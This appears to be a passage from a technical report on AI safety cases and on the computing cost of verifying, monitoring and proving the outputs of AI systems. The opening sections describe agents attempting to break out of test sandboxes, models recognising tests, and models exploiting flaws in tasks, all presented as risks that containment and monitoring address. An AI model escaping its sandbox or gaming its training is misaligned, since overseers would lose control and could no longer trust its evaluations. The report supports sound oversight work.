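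Both incidents happened at stages meant to produce evidence for a deployment decision. Testing relied on the false assumption that the test environment was isolated. For an agent with tools, a team therefore has to verify the sandbox before it can safely verify the model.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra and on cybersecurity, and many training runs and evaluations for this work remained paused until they met the new standard. In September, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence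 to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI now considers that frontier models, the most capable ones, can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. It uses sandboxes and virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts are useful evidence, but the model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend repeating the attempts with checkpoints, intermediate versions saved during frontier training runs.

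### Safety cases that begin before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of the decision to deploy a system. For agents, the safety case has to begin before that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment.

Before training, however, the weights do not yet exist, so the argument has to rest on containment and monitoring. Claims about the model's behaviour can come in only as evidence accumulates. A dynamic safety case links each claim to the events that would undermine it, so that the team knows when to revise it. For an agent, part of it might look like this:

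| Stage | Claim | Evidence | When the team must revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The agent cannot reach outside systems | Existing models have tried to break out and failed | A checkpoint is more capable than those models |
| Use inside the company | The monitor catches serious violations in time | Replays of earlier incidents and deliberately planted violations | Monitorability falls, or the agent gets new tools |
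| Public release | Violations stay below an agreed rate | An evaluation set, with an upper limit on recognised tests | The weights, the prompt or the users' requests change |

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making such arguments about reinforcement learning, but they do not cover deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and set up alerts that automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. According to thezvi's summary, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve a run, and staff should record their dissent.

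The guidelines do not require a full safety case before training may continue. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would provide earlier warning of problems in a dynamic safety case, since an agent's repeated attempts to leave a sandbox undermine the claim about its behaviour even while the claim about containment still holds.

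By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. On 30 November, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. For the first level, the criterion would be whether the developer can reliably monitor the model. They did not specify who would enforce the proposal.

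OpenAI suggests measuring capability using perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from internal code. The audit protocol of Liang and colleagues can prove a committed model's average loss on a text, from which perplexity can be calculated directly.

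## The computing cost of the whole lifecycle

Some checks on an AI system run once, while others run every time the system produces an output. Over the system's life, a monitor that takes a few milliseconds per output can use more computing time than a proof that took all night.

| How often the team pays | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Once per specification | Compiling the specification, and proofs that hold for any network that meets it |
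| At every training step | Worst-case bounds, attacks, execution proofs of training |
| For every version and property | Verification and testing |
| At every inference (one run of the model on one input) | Monitoring, and execution proofs of outputs |

The total is

C = A + Σᵥ (kᵥ · Tᵥ + Fᵥ + Eᵥ) + N · (m + q · z)

where the sum runs over all versions v of the model, and

- A is the cost that arises once per specification
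- Tᵥ is the cost of training version v without any checks, and kᵥ is the factor by which checks during training multiply it
- Fᵥ is the cost of formal verification, added up over all properties
- Eᵥ is the cost of testing
- N is the number of inferences in all copies of the system over its life
- m is the cost of monitoring one inference
- q is the share of inferences that come with an execution proof, and z is the cost of one proof

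All terms need the same unit, such as processor-hours, or money if the stages use different hardware. Replacing kᵥ with kᵥ − 1 counts only the checks.

### Which term dominates

Training accounts for most of the computation when k or T is large. For certified training, k is between about two and six, and when every fine-tuning step needs an execution proof, it is in the thousands. It can also be close to one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that checks each action a learning system proposes and substitutes a safe one where necessary. The shield never added more than 15 per cent to training, because most of the safety analysis happens in advance and so counts towards A.

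The computing cost of training should include discarded runs. Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 trials per random seed were often enough to find good settings for certified training. If each trial took ten hours, as training with MTL-IBP did on CIFAR-10 in CTBench, the 50 trials would take 500 hours to produce one usable network. Verification during this search can be brief, since time limits of 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 250 seconds on TinyImageNet were enough to identify the best settings.

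Verification can take most of the computing time even for tiny networks, and how long it will take is hard to predict. *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports a network of 50 neurons that α,β-CROWN had not fully verified after two hours. The verifier had finished seven of the eight parts of one condition and searched 136 million cases of the last part without finishing it. A computing budget for F therefore needs a time limit and a rule for handling any version whose verification reaches that limit.

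Operation takes most of the computation once N exceeds the computation needed for all versions divided by m + q · z. Many systems reach this point sooner than one might expect.

### A small controller

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor that must estimate its state from sensor readings. They trained each controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state an energy-like number. If a verifier proves that this number falls at every step throughout a region, the quadrotor will settle at its target from anywhere in that region.

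The previous best method searches for states that violate this condition and trains on them. Shi and colleagues instead train on the bounds the verifier will later compute, and split a region when its bounds are too wide.

| | Training on counterexamples | Training on the verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Verification | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Total | 9.0 hours | 2.8 hours |

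Training took 16 times as long, but total computing time fell by more than two thirds, and the region covered by a guarantee was 164 times as large. A team that minimised only training time would have picked the wrong method. Testing adds little to the total, because 30,000 short simulated runs take only minutes.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reports monitoring times for other small control systems. Its monitor verifies the certificate only where the system is about to go. This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, with a step every 0.1 seconds. A monitor on the quadrotor that took 16 milliseconds every 0.1 seconds would use 2.8 hours of computing over 17.5 hours of flight. For a hundred quadrotors flying 1,000 hours each, the total would be 16,000 hours.

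Those hours would not be a separate expense if the processor is on board anyway, but the monitor must finish before the next command is due. Sixteen milliseconds fit easily into a control period of 100 milliseconds, but at 100 commands a second the period is only 10 milliseconds. The controller itself rarely takes too long. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran 40 tiny controllers on a microcontroller with a 128-megahertz processor. Each inference took between 10 and 259 microseconds, less than 2.6 per cent of the control period.

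A monitor can also work while the robot is carrying out its current action. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), the monitor computes for about 27 milliseconds per step, but the robot waits only 0.008 milliseconds longer. The 27 milliseconds count towards m because the hardware has to supply that computing time, but how fast the robot can react depends on the 0.008 milliseconds. None of 500 measured steps missed its deadline of 100 milliseconds. If the steps were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of steps miss the deadline. At ten steps a second, that could still mean a late step about every 17 seconds on average.

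### A language model service

Now take a company that runs a language model with 13 billion parameters and receives a million prompts a day, each 2,048 tokens long. With the published proving time of 803 seconds per prompt on one A100, proving every prompt pass needs

1,000,000 · 803 / 86,400 ≈ 9,300

A100 processors running continuously. Proving one per cent of the passes needs about 93.

Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists an A100 with 40 gigabytes at $1.99 an hour before tax, and Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists a machine with one such processor at $2. At Lambda's price a proof costs 44 cents, so a day of proofs costs about $444,000 for all prompts and $4,400 for one per cent of them. (Lambda rents these machines first come, first served, so a company that wanted 9,300 of them would have to negotiate.)

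Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 249 times as long as running it. By that ratio, the company could process all its prompts without proofs on about 37 processors. Proving one per cent of the prompts would require about two and a half times as much hardware as processing them all. If monitoring added the 20 per cent that OpenAI estimates for its own monitored runs, it would need about seven more processors.

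These figures exclude generated tokens. If a proof could cover the whole conversation at the same rate per token, full coverage of 500-token answers would require roughly 2,300 more processors.

Faster proof systems could reduce the cost considerably. The vendor Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens a second for a larger model. At that speed, a million prompts a day would need about 450 H100 processors. At Lambda's highest listed price for a single H100, $4.29 an hour, they would cost $46,000 a day, about a tenth of the first figure. Even if the claim holds up, the company running the model would still have to pay for several times more hardware than it needs to generate the answers.

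The audit that Liang and colleagues propose covers a whole version and is far cheaper. For a model of this size, it takes about half an hour of A100 time per version, including the commitment to the weights, and costs roughly a dollar. But only the daily proofs establish that the company used those weights to produce its answers.

### What a random sample detects

The company does not have to prove every answer to make cheating risky. If D passes deviate from the declared computation and each pass has a chance q of selection, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ᴰ. When 0.1 per cent of a million passes deviate, D is 1,000:

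| Share proved | A100 processors | Cost per day | Chance of detecting 1,000 deviating passes | Chance of detecting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93 | $4,400 | 99.996% | 9.6% |
| 0.3% | 28 | $1,300 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | $44 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

About 3,000 proofs are enough to detect a deviation of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many prompts the service receives. If the deviation lasts, the proofs can be spread over many days, so a single A100, which completes about 108 a day, could detect it within four weeks. Sampling is weak against rare deviations, as the right-hand column shows. A company that uses different weights for only ten selected customers a day will probably go undetected, though the deviation may matter a great deal to those customers.

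The calculation also assumes that the company commits to its outputs before it learns which ones it has to prove. Otherwise it could run the advertised model for the selected prompts and a smaller one for the rest. One workable procedure is:

1. Every hour, the company publishes a fingerprint of all prompts and outputs from that hour, tied to its commitment to the weights.
2. A random number that the company can neither predict nor influence then selects the passes.
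3. The company proves the selected passes, and a missing proof counts as a deviation.

Customers need a way to check that the fingerprint includes their own conversations, because the company could leave out the ones it handled differently.

Committing takes little enough computation to do for every pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds for committing to all the intermediate values of one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. A million commitments would take 1.6 hours on one processor. In the paper's protocol, the company reveals a few of the committed values, which takes a fraction of a millisecond, instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof, which takes 388 seconds. The protocol relies on an assumption about how separable the internal values of different models are, so its evidence is weaker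 than a cryptographic proof. Its proofs are 3.4 megabytes each, so a million a day would come to 3.4 terabytes.

### What joining the stages saves, and what it adds

A unified framework can lower F by starting verification from work already done in other stages. Shi and colleagues pass the subregions from training to the verifier, so it does not have to find the same splits again. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives the same reason for training on the verifier's bounds. After a small update, the verifier can start from the case splits of the old proof. If each of ten versions took 8.9 hours to verify and reuse cut the time for the last nine to a third, the total would fall from 89 hours to about 36. The savings from training and from reusing old proofs may not multiply, since a proof that is already short leaves little to reuse.

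Execution proofs similarly take less time per token when each proof covers more tokens. In measurements by Xia and colleagues, opening the commitment to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds per fine-tuning step whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. For inference, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the proving time for a layer by only 42 per cent.

Connecting the tools adds computation. With CAISAR, for instance, building unit conversions into the network made one verifier time out more often. An execution proof covers a rounded copy of the network, which also needs verification and so counts as another version in the formula. Cao and colleagues avoid a similar extra check by searching for small networks from the start instead of compressing a verified one.

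A framework that compares file fingerprints also prevents a team from skipping a check unnoticed after an update. Adopting one may therefore increase the amount of computation, because the team must now run checks it used to skip. Frequent updates increase it further. Verifying the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 takes 75 hours per version, so a team that updates such a network daily needs at least four graphics processors to keep up.

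### Computing time and expert labour

Processor-hours are a poor measure of what a small project costs. At $2 an hour, the 6.2 hours that Shi and colleagues saved on the quadrotor are worth about $12, or seven minutes of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The saving matters because the engineer can see the result the same afternoon and try again. For the language model service, computing is the larger expense, since $444,000 a day would pay for 4,440 hours of engineering at the same rate.

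Within the testing term of the formula, human labor can take much longer than computation. A network can process 30,000 camera images in five minutes, but a person who takes ten seconds to label each image needs 83 hours. The 2.8 hours reported for the quadrotor similarly exclude the time spent writing its equations of motion and deciding what the controller should guarantee.

With a single specification, engineers don't have to keep separate copies of a property consistent, but someone has to build and maintain the connections between the tools. If building them takes 400 hours and maintaining them takes 10 hours for each new version of the system, and the framework saves 30 hours per version, the team recovers the initial 400 hours after 20 versions. That takes just under five months for a team that updates its model every week and ten years for a team that certifies a new controller twice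 a year.
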